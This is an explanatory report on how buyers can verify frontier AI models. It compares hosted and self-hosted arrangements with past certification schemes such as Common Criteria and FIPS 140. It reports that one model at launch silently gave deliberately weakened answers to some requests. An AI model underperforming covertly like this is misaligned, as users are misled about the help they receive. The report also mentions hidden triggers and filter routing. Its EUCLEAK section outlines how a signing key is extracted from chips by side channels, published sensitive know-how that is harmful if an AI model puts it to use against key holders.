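# Verifying a frontier AI model before relying on it: hosted APIs compared with self-hosted models

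## The four ways to obtain a model, and the claims a buyer needs to check

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time. Most of them are large language models, programs that respond to text with text. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. An organization can rent such a model through a hosted API, sending requests to machines that the vendor or a cloud company controls. Or it can self-host, by downloading a model that the developer has published and running it on its own machines. For most office work, the choice depends mainly on price and convenience. But it also determines how much the organization can find out for itself about the model, which matters in a defence ministry, a bank, a hospital or an electricity grid, where a wrong answer or an outage can do serious damage.

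A buyer wants assurance, meaning justified confidence in a stated claim about a product, based on evidence that someone can name. The claim must be specific, such as "The model running today is the one we tested in March", because a claim like "The model is safe" is too vague. Whether the buyer can check a specific claim like this one depends heavily on how they obtained the model.

### A grid operator with 2,000 alerts a day

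A hypothetical national electricity-grid operator has monitoring software that raises about 2,000 security alerts a day, such as a failed login at a substation, a maintenance laptop connecting at three in the morning, or a control server sending data to an unfamiliar address. Nearly all are harmless. The operator wants a model to read each alert and sort it into one of three categories: wake someone up, look at it today, or file it. People still decide what to do, but mostly about the alerts the model has marked as most urgent.

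A missed alert looks like a correct answer because the model classifies a real intrusion as a false alarm and no error message appears. The operator may find out weeks later, when the intruder uses the access.

Data can leak even when every answer the model gives is correct. Alerts contain machine names, network addresses, software versions and sometimes known weaknesses. A month of them would give an attacker a fairly good picture of the network, and leaked copies can't be recalled.

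If the service suddenly stops, however, everyone notices at once. The operator can return to sorting alerts by hand if it has kept the staff, and the damage is a backlog that grows by about one alert every 43 seconds. That backlog is tolerable on a quiet Sunday but dangerous during an attack. Such interruptions do happen. Anthropic suspended access to a new model, Claude Fable 5, three days after its launch in June 2026, according to a notice on the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The cause was a US export-control directive. According to the SANS Institute, a security training organization, the directive barred foreign nationals from using the model.

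A remedy for one of these harms can worsen another. Moving the model onto the operator's own machines makes leaks and sudden withdrawal less likely, but if the best models cannot be downloaded, it may lead to more missed alerts.

### From a request to an answer

A model consists of an architecture, which specifies a very large calculation, and weights, the numbers learned in training that the calculation uses. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who has them can copy them. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a 2024 brief from a Washington think tank, makes the usual distinction between open-weight and closed models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights so that users can inspect, modify and run the model, though the training data and code usually stay private. Developers of closed models keep the weights secret and offer access only through an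 API.

A model's weights need a serving stack, meaning the software, hardware and settings around them, to produce answers. When an alert arrives, the stack inserts it into a prompt template, a fixed text with instructions, and splits the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) divides what follows into three phases. The request first waits for a scheduler to assign it a processor. A "prefill" phase then runs the whole prompt through the model in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. A "decode" phase produces the rest one token at a time, feeding each new token back in, until the model produces a special end token. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a setting in the stack determines whether the most likely one is always picked or the choice is partly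 random. If the choice is partly random, two runs can sort the same alert into different piles.

Engineers can change a lot here without retraining the model. *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026) surveys methods for just one component, the cache that stores intermediate results so the stack doesn't have to recompute them, and none of these methods changes the trained weights or the architecture. A host can also store the weights at lower precision, using fewer digits per number, which makes answers cheaper to produce and sometimes changes them slightly.

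Filters and routing probably matter more to the grid operator. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. In Fable 5, the version for general use, separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests. When a request touches on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into a competing model, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is notified. Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, comes without the cybersecurity filter. Anthropic kept both versions in its November 2026 release, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and organizations doing defensive work can apply for the less restricted one.

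At launch, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered the switch. For the grid operator, 5% would be 100 alerts a day, but the figure is almost useless to the operator because it is an average that includes lawyers, programmers and accountants, while all of the operator's requests are about security. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute told CSO, a trade publication for security managers, that his routine work on incident response and detection went to the weaker model automatically. Those were early tests, and filters change, but if an operator bought Fable 5 that month, Opus 4.8 might have sorted a large part of its alerts.

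Ordinary faults also occur at the same level. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic eventually found three separate bugs, which InfoQ (2025) placed in the infrastructure, the routing logic and the compilation of code for a service that ran on three hardware platforms. Anthropic closed the case on September 17, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Customers still had the same model, but from the outside a broken serving stack is hard to tell from a switch to a different model.

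### Who holds, runs, changes and sees what

Hosted API and self-hosting are the two ends of a range. Four arrangements cover most of what a buyer will meet.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who operates the machines | Who can change the system | Who can see the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through a hosted API | The vendor, sometimes with a cloud partner | The vendor or the cloud partner | The vendor | The vendor or its partner, within limits the contract sets |
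| Open-weight model on a third party's machines | Anyone who downloads them | The hosting company | The hosting company | The hosting company |
| Open-weight model, self-hosted | Anyone, including the buyer | The buyer | The buyer | The buyer |
| Closed model in an isolated deployment | The vendor, with a guarded copy inside the separated environment | A cloud company, a contractor or the buyer | Depends on the contract | The buyer and whoever runs the environment; sometimes vendor staff |

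For hosted APIs, the last column has changed a lot in 2026. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days to detect misuse, including traffic from customers who use the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Banks and other regulated customers objected. In September, Anthropic announced a scheme in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that lets customers keep the stored traffic in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated monitoring still scans the traffic, but the warnings go to the customer's staff. In August, OpenAI had promised eligible customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it keeps no prompts or answers once it has processed a request, apart from images flagged as possible child abuse material, and that its staff cannot read them. Terms like these reduce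 the risk of leaks because fewer lasting copies exist. But the alerts must still reach the model in readable form, on machines that the grid operator does not control.

In the second arrangement, the hosting company and the developer usually have no business relationship. The host picks the precision, the template and the hardware, and the developer may have no contract with the buyer. The advantage for the buyer is that it can take the same weights to another host or download them itself.

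A buyer that self-hosts appears in every column of the table. CSIS counted this as a security advantage for the Pentagon, which could run an open model on its own infrastructure without certifying an outside developer. The buyer also runs the serving stack, so it has to find bugs like the ones Anthropic had in 2025. It pays for hardware and specialists, and usually gets a somewhat weaker model.

An isolated deployment is a closed model in a separated environment, such as a classified cloud, where the vendor's ordinary remote access is cut off. Such deployments are no longer unusual. In May 2026 the US Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Civilian buyers can also run Gemini on their own premises, in two forms described in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (2026) by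 Muninder Sambi, the Google vice president in charge of the product. One is fully disconnected and runs on hardware that Google supplies. The other runs on the customer's own hardware but stays connected, and Google manages the software. The connected form would sit in the grid operator's own building, but Google would still largely control updates, so the location of the machines is a poor guide to who controls them.

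Contracts differ just as much inside classified clouds. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it runs the safety filters itself, updates them at its own discretion and keeps security-cleared employees involved. Anthropic has described nearly the reverse in litigation with the Pentagon. According to AI News (2026), one of its executives wrote in a court statement that staff cannot log in to alter or disable the model, that updates need the approval of the government and its cloud provider, and that the company cannot see what military users type. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Amazon Web Services and the software contractor Palantir operated the platform and the cloud. OpenAI was arguing that it had kept its safeguards, and Anthropic that it could not sabotage a customer. The grid operator could not learn from either account what its own contract would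 provide.

### Five claims and three grades of evidence

Whatever the arrangement, the operator needs to check five claims before it lets the model near its alerts:

- Origin: who made the model, from what data and earlier models, and through whose hands it has passed since.
- Identity: the model that answers is the one the operator bought and tested, inside the same serving stack.
- Behaviour: it sorts this operator's alerts well enough, and no hidden trigger makes it do something else. Most of the protection against missed alerts lies here.
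- Control of change: who can update, restrict or withdraw the model, and with how much warning.
- Records: what logs remain, who holds them, and whether an investigator could work out from them why a particular alert ended up in the wrong pile. Logs in someone else's hands are also copies that can leak.

Evidence for any of these claims comes in three grades: the buyer has checked the claim, an independent party has checked it (such as an accredited laboratory or a government institute with nothing to sell), or the vendor has stated it. A vendor's statement has some value, particularly in a contract, where the vendor can be held liable if it is false. But the buyer cannot tell from the statement alone whether the vendor is honestly mistaken.

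The grade records who checked a claim but not how much access they had to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, from white-box access, where the auditor can also examine the weights and the activity inside the model. White-box auditors can mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and retrain it to see what behaviour emerges. A third kind, "outside-the-box" access, covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results. An open-weight model gives its buyer white-box access but often very little outside-the-box access. A closed model normally gives the buyer only black-box access, even in an isolated deployment where the weights are stored on site. A laboratory's month of testing with the weights can therefore provide better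 evidence than a buyer's afternoon of prompting, even though the buyer's check has the higher grade.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum access any auditor should get, partly because its results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Those results hold only while the system stays the same. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut Fable 5's blocks on biology questions by about 85% in August 2026. The model kept the same name, but refusal rates measured in June no longer applied to it.

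The grade for the claim "this is version X" depends heavily on the arrangement. A self-hosting operator can settle the claim in minutes by computing a hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one digit of the file changes, and comparing it with the hash the developer has published. This is a strong check by the buyer, but it covers only the weights and doesn't show how the developer made them.

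If a third party hosts the same open-weight model, the operator has the host's claim to be serving that model, and can test it by running the published weights elsewhere and comparing the answers. The test is rough because unaltered copies can also give slightly different answers on different hardware.

In an isolated deployment, the party that runs the environment can fingerprint the files on arrival, if the contract allows it, and check every month that they have not changed. The buyer can also test the installed copy. Anthropic told a US appeals court that the Pentagon can do so before deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). These checks give good evidence that the model has not changed since it arrived, but the buyer still relies on the vendor's word that the files were version X to begin with. A cloud company can offer little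 independent confirmation of this if it sells access to the model.

When an operator uses a closed model through a hosted API, the vendor's software writes the version name in each reply, and the operator has no reference copy to check it against. Even an accurate version name can mislead. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened help with some requests about developing frontier AI models without telling the user, and those answers were still correctly labeled Fable 5. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and after criticism it decided to make the restriction visible (Fortune, 2026). Sorting alerts was unlikely to trigger the restriction. Customers knew of it because Anthropic had disclosed it in the model's system card, the technical document that it publishes with each release.

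## How commercial software is certified, and what it costs

A system card is a vendor's account of its own product. Buyers of ordinary software have relied on such accounts for decades. Much of what a bank or a grid operator runs is commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) software, which vendors sell ready-made to many customers. The buyer usually can't read the source code and has little say in the design, so governments set up schemes in which someone other than the vendor examines the product. The track record of these schemes gives some idea of what a certificate for an AI model might be worth.

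### A firewall goes through Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. In the United States, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) runs the evaluations. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) founded NIAP in 1997, and the NSA later took over the validation work. Much of the public evidence on NIAP's performance comes from *Information Assurance* (2006), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress.

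A vendor that wants to sell a firewall to the Defense Department first chooses a laboratory to evaluate it and negotiates a price. In 2006 there were ten accredited commercial laboratories. A NIST program reviews them every year, but accreditation only certifies that a laboratory is competent and follows the standards. The vendor pays the laboratory that evaluates its product, and the main safeguard against leniency is NIAP's review of the laboratory's work.

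The vendor then looks for a protection profile, a standard set of security requirements for one class of product, such as firewalls. Government agencies can write these profiles to state their needs. Profiles were optional for vendors in 2006, but NIAP has since made them the basis of its evaluations.

The vendor also writes a security target, which specifies the security claims the laboratory will evaluate for this particular firewall and the environment the firewall will operate in. The rest of the evaluation depends on this document. For example, the laboratory tests the logging if the target includes a claim that the firewall logs every failed login, but it may never examine the remote-management page if the target leaves that page out.

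Next, the laboratory studies the vendor's documentation and tests the firewall against the target. When it finds a flaw, the vendor can fix it or withdraw the affected feature from the evaluation. A withdrawn feature can still ship with the product, but the certificate doesn't cover it.

NIAP's validators follow the work and check the results. The process diagram in the printed GAO study shows that the laboratory's full evaluation report stays confidential. NIAP publishes a validation report that summarizes it, then issues a certificate and adds the firewall to its public list. The listing means that the product met the claims in its security target. The Committee on National Security Systems, the interdepartmental body that sets the buying policy, has pointed out that a listing does not by itself make a product secure. Later failures in certified products from Ivanti and Infineon support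 this.

Vendors go through this process largely because of a federal policy. Since July 2002, agencies buying commercial security products for national security systems, which hold classified information or serve intelligence, military command or weapons, have had to choose evaluated ones. The policy accepted a NIAP certificate, a Common Criteria certificate from a partner country or, for encryption, a separate NIST validation. It exempted older purchases, and agencies could defer compliance case by case if no evaluated product met the need. Other agencies could choose to use the list of evaluated products, and ten of those GAO surveyed did.

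### What the assurance levels measure, and their price

Common Criteria defines seven evaluation assurance levels. They indicate how much analysis and testing the product has been through, so a level 4 firewall doesn't necessarily have more security features than a level 2 firewall. GAO summarized them as follows:

| Level | Focus | What the evaluation involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functionality | Independent testing against a specification, for cases where threats are not serious |
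| 2 | Structure | Low to moderate independent assurance |
| 3 | Methodology | Independent confirmation of some of the vendor's tests, and evidence that the vendor looked for obvious vulnerabilities |
| 4 | Methodology and design | An independent search for obvious vulnerabilities; moderate to high assurance for ordinary commercial products |
| 5 | Semiformal design | A rigorous development approach, and resistance to attackers of moderate ability |
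| 6 | Semiformal verified design | Resistance to attackers of high ability, for specialized products in high-risk situations |
| 7 | Formal design | Complete independent confirmation of the vendor's tests, for extremely high-risk situations |

Independent evaluators begin searching for vulnerabilities themselves at level 4, and only for obvious ones. Above that level, the NSA had to do the additional testing, and the international recognition arrangement no longer applied.

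At a conference in October 2004, NIAP's director at the time, Jean Schaffer, said that a level 2 evaluation cost $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months, while level 4 cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years (Yasin, 2004, *NIAP chief touts Common Criteria*). She was defending the program against complaints about cost and delay. Daniel Kent of Cisco said that 10 to 18 months was common and six would be ideal, according to FCW's *GAO* (2006), a trade-press article about the study. *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007) repeats an estimate of two years and $250,000 for a typical evaluation.

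The estimates differ partly because laboratories and vendors measure different periods. Laboratories count from signing the contract to finishing testing, while vendors count from deciding to seek a certificate to receiving it. Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors need about six months on average to complete the documentation before testing can begin. Adding those six months to Schaffer's four to six months for level 2 gives 10 to 12 months, which is within Kent's range.

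These prices are two decades old, and NIAP has since stopped using the levels for its own evaluations. It now tests products against protection profiles, which set out in advance the tests required for each product class. Other countries still issue certificates by level, so buyers will still see level numbers in brochures.

### What the agencies got for it

GAO surveyed 24 federal agencies, and all of them replied. Eighteen had bought NIAP-evaluated products, and 15 of those reported benefits. Eleven said the availability of evaluated products helped them decide what to buy, and nine valued the thorough and accurate documentation. But 10 of the 18 found that products on the list of evaluated products were not the most current versions, and seven could not find products they needed on it. GAO did not verify the answers, so these are the agencies' opinions.

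The delays looked likely to get worse. NIAP lost about ten validators in fiscal year 2005, and a replacement typically needed 12 to 24 months of training. The number of products in evaluation had grown from about 20 in 2002 to 142 in February 2006, and five to seven more arrived every month. Vendors could have helped with the outdated list by submitting products before their public release, or by having NIAP validate only the changes in a new version. GAO visited seven vendors and mentioned only one that had submitted a product before release.

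NIAP officials said that evaluations found software flaws in nearly all products and led to two or three fixes each on average. One laboratory found documentation flaws in all 90 products it had evaluated. Officials at six of the seven vendors said that the process had improved how they develop software, which would also benefit products that had not been evaluated.

At Schaffer's level 2 prices, an average of two or three fixes per evaluation works out to between $33,000 and $85,000 per fix. This calculation is crude, because the average covers evaluations at all levels and a certificate has other uses. The evaluation was good value if one of the fixes closed a hole that would have let an intruder into a substation, but not if all of them corrected minor errors. GAO could not settle the question because NIAP had not collected and analyzed data on findings, flaws and fixes. The laboratories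 had such data, but they had signed nondisclosure agreements with the vendors.

Schaffer said in 2004 that testing had removed exploitable flaws from 30% of products and that about 40% had gained new or extended security features. According to the Defense Department's reply to GAO, most of the program's figures from 2004 and 2005 came from informal queries to the laboratories, gathered for presentations. The figures may well be right, but they don't show how serious the flaws were or how many the laboratories missed.

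Schaffer also said that every product evaluated so far had passed. The evaluations are more demanding than that suggests, because vendors fix flaws or withdraw features along the way and may give up before the end. But if every product that finishes passes, a buyer can't use a pass to tell a strong product from a weak one. To do that, the buyer has to read the security target and the validation report.

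GAO recommended that NIAP consider collecting and publishing summary figures, and the Defense Department agreed. In 2007 the department wrote that NIAP's staff, on a tight budget, had concentrated on reorganizing the validation process and on charging vendors for it. GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented, but recorded its other recommendation, on training for vendors, as implemented.

### Encryption modules and the FIPS 140 queue

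A cryptographic module encrypts data and handles the keys. If the grid operator uses a hosted API, one of these modules protects each alert on its way to the vendor. FIPS 140 is the US standard for such modules, and NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the validation program together. More than 1,000 validated modules are active, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. Federal agencies that need encryption must use validated modules. NIST regards data encrypted by any other module as unprotected.

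Under FIPS 140, as under Common Criteria, the vendor hires an accredited laboratory, and government staff review its report. But FIPS 140 sets the requirements for each of its four levels, so the vendor can't choose its own claims. This is possible because FIPS 140 covers a narrower subject. An encryption algorithm has a published specification, so a laboratory can feed it known inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Nobody has a specification like this for sorting security alerts correctly.

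Government review has been the bottleneck. Jason Lawlor of the testing laboratory Lightship Security estimated that the whole program had about 15 people. In October 2025, *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor 2025) estimated that a typical validation at the lowest level took about a year, of which testing took two to four months. On September 24, 2025, the government listed 236 modules in process, and another 243 were still with the laboratories.

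By November 24, 2026, the government's list had shrunk to 182 modules, 174 of which NIST identified by name. Of those 174, 72 were under review, 50 were waiting for a laboratory to respond to reviewers' comments, and only 12 were waiting for a review to begin. Eight of the 12 had entered that stage within the past month. The other four, all from the storage maker SK hynix, had been in it since 2025. A module stays in that stage until the laboratory has paid NIST's fee, so the delay may not be NIST's fault. Lawlor had reported a target of no queue by mid-2026, and by November the queue of modules waiting for a review to begin was nearly gone.

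The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on sec-certs, a site that takes regular snapshots of NIST's list, shows that a security component made by Amazon Web Services joined the list in May 2025 and reached the final stage 377 days later. It spent 329 of those days waiting for a reviewer, 25 in review and 23 in the exchange of comments. A Google module that sec-certs first recorded on the list in January 2026 spent at least 192 days there, including about three weeks of review and comments.

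Vendors have noticed the improvement. The software company SafeLogic submitted a module on May 19, 2026, and expected its certificate before the end of the year (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). Six months after the submission, NIST's reviewers were working through the laboratory's responses to their comments. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that a FIPS 140-3 validation can easily cost $200,000 or more in fees, laboratory work and consultancy. It also gives a wait of nearly two years before a review can begin, which no longer matches NIST's list.

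The queue had been much longer in early 2024. NIST had begun accepting modules for review under the new version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, in 2022, but only 19 had completed validation by February 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. NIST responded by offering interim certificates from June 2024. These were valid for two years instead of five and were open to vendors that had submitted a module before January 2024. To issue them faster, the program relied more on the laboratory's submission and did less oversight of its own, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual*. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024), by the testing laboratory atsec, attributes "reduced assurance" to less rigorous review. Submissions for interim certificates closed on December 1, 2024.

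NIST credits the interim option with greatly speeding up its processing, but according to Lawlor's slides, the 2024 measures did not significantly shorten the wait. Both could be true if new modules joined the queue about as fast as old ones left it. A buyer can't tell from a brochure advertising a "FIPS 140-3 validated" module which kind of review it had, and has to look up the certificate and check how long it lasts.

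### When a validated module needs a patch

Suppose someone discovers a serious vulnerability in the module that encrypts the grid operator's alerts, and the vendor releases a patch the next day. The module's certificate names an exact version and the environment in which the laboratory tested it. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) explains that the old version keeps its validation, despite the known vulnerability, and the patched version initially has none.

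NIST strongly recommends patching anyway and then having the vendor submit the new version for expedited revalidation. But it leaves the decision to each organization, saying it lacks the information and the authority to decide for them. This advice is sensible, though awkward for a federal agency whose rules require validated encryption. The grid operator in the example could install the patch and record why, unless a regulator or contract requires a valid certificate.

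How much retesting the vendor needs depends on the change:

- If the change does not affect security, the laboratory confirms this and retests only what the change touched.
- If the change fixes a publicly catalogued vulnerability, the laboratory checks that the vendor has changed nothing else of substance, tests the affected requirements and runs a reduced set of regression tests, which check that the rest still works.
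- If less than 30% of the security-relevant parts have changed, the laboratory runs the full set of regression tests. The limit applies separately to each category, such as algorithms or self-tests, so two changed services out of ten count as 20%.
- Beyond that, the vendor has a new module and starts again.

Once a revalidation for a vulnerability is complete, NIST normally removes the old version from the certificate, which effectively revokes that version's certification. An operator that waited for the revalidation before updating is then running a version that is both vulnerable and uncertified.

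Certificates can also lapse even if the product hasn't changed. NIST set September 21, 2026, as the last day agencies could put modules validated under the older FIPS 140-2 standard into new systems, though agencies may keep using those modules in existing ones.

The 30% rule works because engineers can list a module's services and count the ones they changed. It's hard to see how anyone would do this for a language model. Retraining may slightly alter billions of weights, and the share that changed can't be used to predict how many alerts the model will sort differently.

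### Cloud services and FedRAMP

Common Criteria and FIPS 140 are both designed for products that stay unchanged long enough for a laboratory to test them. The US government uses the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) for cloud services, which their providers run and update. An independent assessor checks the provider's security controls, such as who can reach customer data and how quickly staff install patches. A federal agency then authorizes the service for its own use, and other agencies can reuse the evidence. The provider must keep reporting on its security after authorization.

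FedRAMP is the existing scheme closest to what a buyer of a hosted API needs. It covers machines, staff and data handling, so it is relevant to the operator's worry about leaks, but it doesn't assess whether the model gives good answers.

In January 2024, GAO reported that agencies' and providers' estimates of the cost of an authorization ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because they counted different things. In March 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs the program, announced FedRAMP 20x, a faster route intended to replace much of the written documentation with automated checks. The pilot let providers apply without an agency sponsor. Automated checks suit a service that changes every week because the provider can rerun them after each change. But the provider's own systems produce the results, so an assessor has to confirm that the checks measure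 what they are supposed to.

### Suppliers vouching for themselves

The cheapest arrangement is to ask the supplier for a signed statement. Under rules that took full effect in 2024, companies selling software to US agencies had to attest on a common government form that they followed certain secure development practices, and no laboratory was involved.

The Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, ended the government-wide attestation requirement on January 23, 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). In a memorandum quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), the office called the old rules "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and criticized them for neglecting insecure hardware. Each agency now decides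 what to require. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) explains that agencies may still ask for the form or for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, but do not have to.

Some in the industry had not found the form a burden. Steve Lipner, who runs the software security industry group SAFECode, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* (2026) that a company with a mature security program would almost certainly meet its requirements already. SAFECode's main complaint was that the form covered only some of the practices in NIST's framework for secure development.

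A private buyer like the grid operator can no longer assume that a supplier to the US government has signed the standard form, but it can still write the same statements into its own contract.

### What a buyer could not easily produce alone

The laboratories' most valuable asset is probably their access to vendors' internal material. A Common Criteria laboratory reads the vendor's development documentation, and Lawlor's outline of a FIPS 140 validation includes a review of the source code. Vendors accept this because the laboratory signs a nondisclosure agreement and because a large market depends on the result. If a single grid operator asked for a firewall's source code, the vendor would most likely refuse.

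Certification also gives the vendor a reason to address flaws. A laboratory that finds one in a feature under evaluation can withhold its approval until the vendor has dealt with it, while a customer can only report it.

Buyers also share the cost of evaluation. In February 2006, 22 countries recognized Common Criteria certificates up to level 4 issued by nine of them. A vendor could pay for one evaluation and sell the product in all 22 countries, presumably recovering the money through the price. Few buyers would commission a level 4 evaluation if each had to pay $300,000 or more for its own.

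The public record identifies exactly what the laboratory tested. The operator can compare the version number on a FIPS 140 certificate with the one on its own machines in a few minutes, without the vendor's cooperation. For a Common Criteria product, the operator also has to read the security target and decide whether the environment it describes resembles its own control rooms and substations. GAO left that judgment to the buyer because neither the laboratory nor NIAP knows where the product will be installed.

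## What certified products still got wrong

In 2024, buyers could have learned from the evaluation documents for Ivanti Connect Secure that the laboratory had not tested the product's main feature. Connect Secure is a virtual private network (VPN), which gives staff an encrypted connection to an organization's internal network over the internet. A grid operator might use one to let an engineer check on a substation from home. On February 23, 2024, NIAP certified Connect Secure and a companion product, Ivanti Policy Secure, which controls which users and devices can join a network. By then, attackers had been exploiting flaws in both products for weeks.

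### Certified six weeks after the first warning

The fullest account is DoD OIG's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025), a September advisory from the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General. Together with an earlier audit from the same office, it gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 5–6, 2023 | The laboratory searches public records for known vulnerabilities in the two products |
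| December 15, 2023 | The laboratory completes its evaluation reports |
| January 10, 2024 | Ivanti discloses two serious vulnerabilities |
| January 19, 2024 | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, orders civilian agencies to mitigate them immediately |
| January 29, 2024 | The NSA issues an emergency directive for national security systems |
| January 31, 2024 | Ivanti discloses two more vulnerabilities |
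| February 6, 2024 | The laboratory searches again and does limited retesting with Ivanti's patches installed |
| February 8, 2024 | Ivanti discloses a fifth vulnerability and starts releasing replacement patches |
| February 23, 2024 | NIAP certifies both products |
| May 14, 2024 | The Inspector General's office notifies NIAP of the problem |
| July 30, 2025 | Both products are still on NIAP's list |

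The laboratory ran its second search two days too early to find the fifth vulnerability. NIAP officials said they had relied on the laboratory's statement that Ivanti had patched the flaws, and hadn't known about the fifth one or the replacement patches. NIAP's policy barred certifying products with known vulnerabilities, but no rule required its staff to search again just before issuing a certificate.

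The NSA runs NIAP, so one part of the agency certified two products while another part's emergency directive about them was in effect. The public version of the advisory redacts the directive's terms, but a later passage describes an order to disconnect products immediately and indefinitely. NIAP staff had access to the portal that carries these directives, but again no rule required them to check it. CISA disclosed in March 2024 that attackers had used the Ivanti flaws to get into two of its own systems.

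The certification also failed to test Connect Secure's main feature, its VPN. Ivanti had chosen to have the product tested against NIAP's protection profile for network devices, which covers what any router or firewall needs, such as administrator logins, audit logs and signed updates. That profile assumes that a device gives no assurance about the traffic passing through it, but protecting that traffic is the purpose of a VPN. NIAP also had a VPN profile, which the laboratories had used for more than 97% of the VPNs on the list. Testing against it might still have missed the January flaws, because the laboratory searched for vulnerabilities that were already public.

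NIAP has since changed several of its rules. Since February 2025, an evaluation has had to cover a product's core functionality, which NIAP defines as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed", according to atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*. A policy revised in May 2025 requires laboratories to search CISA's website too. Atsec's *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation* points out that mainly "crucial" vulnerabilities keep a product off the list under this policy. That looks narrower than the old ban on any known vulnerability. In July 2025 NIAP gave itself the power to withdraw certificates from products that a national directive prohibits. It also promised a final search before each listing and, by February 2026, a website showing which features the laboratory did and did not test.

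The Inspector General's office left one recommendation unresolved, to take the Ivanti products off the list. NIAP had removed the versions it certified in 2024 but kept newer ones certified on June 27, 2025, and the NSA's directive was still in force that August. The newer certificate for Connect Secure has the same gap as the old one. According to NIAP's *Validation Report for the Ivanti Connect Secure 22.7R2* (2025), customers may use the VPN functions, but the evaluation gives no assurance that they work correctly. Testing began in October 2024, four months before the rule on core functionality, which is probably why the rule didn't help.

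### Eighty evaluations of the same library

The Ivanti evaluation was light, and the laboratory did not specifically look for vulnerabilities beyond the "obvious" ones. Security chips go through much harder evaluations. They store secret keys in passports, bank cards and login tokens, and must protect those keys even when an attacker is holding the device.

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed how to extract a secret key from chips made by Infineon, one of the biggest manufacturers. The flaw was in a cryptographic library that Infineon supplied with its chips. It had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, each at one of the top two of the five levels of vulnerability assessment.

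To sign a message, the chip picks a fresh secret number *k* and computes

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

Here *h* is a fingerprint of the message, *d* is the private key, *r* is a number derived from *k* that forms part of the signature, and *N* is a public constant. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the formula and get the private key:

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*

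The chip therefore has to hide *k* completely, even from someone who measures how long each step takes. Infineon's routine for computing *k*⁻¹ took slightly longer for some values than for others. The library first multiplied *k* by a random number to disguise it, but that number was too small.

An attacker needs a few minutes with the opened device, a probe that picks up the chip's electromagnetic signals, and about a day of computing. Roche estimated that the basic equipment costs about €10,000, though he used a more expensive oscilloscope to attack a YubiKey, a popular login token.

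Unlike the evaluation laboratories, Roche did not have the library's source code. He bought a programmable smart card with a similar chip, loaded it with keys he had chosen, and worked out the library's method from the signals. The project took two years, including a period in 2023 when he had given up.

The laboratories' access probably didn't help because nobody had told them this algorithm, a version of Euclid's method for finding common divisors, might be vulnerable. Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on it, and he quotes a 2020 paper that considered it safe. An evaluator working through the known attacks could have read the relevant lines without suspecting a problem. The 80 evaluations were also unlikely to have all been fresh examinations. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) write in *sec-certs*, the study behind the site of that name, that the laboratory that first evaluated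 a product usually does the later re-evaluations too.

Infineon had a working patch by July 2024. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had switched to its own library in May, but customers can't update the keys they already own. Germany's certification body, the BSI, issued new certificates for three Infineon products with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. Roche advised people to keep using the affected tokens because they protect against phishing, which is far more common than someone borrowing a key and opening it up.

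### When the standard is the problem

Evaluators can also test a product correctly and still approve something unsafe if the standard itself is unsafe. The best-known example is Dual_EC, a random number generator that the NSA championed and NIST standardized in 2006. Encryption needs such generators to be unpredictable, because anyone who can predict their output can work out the keys.

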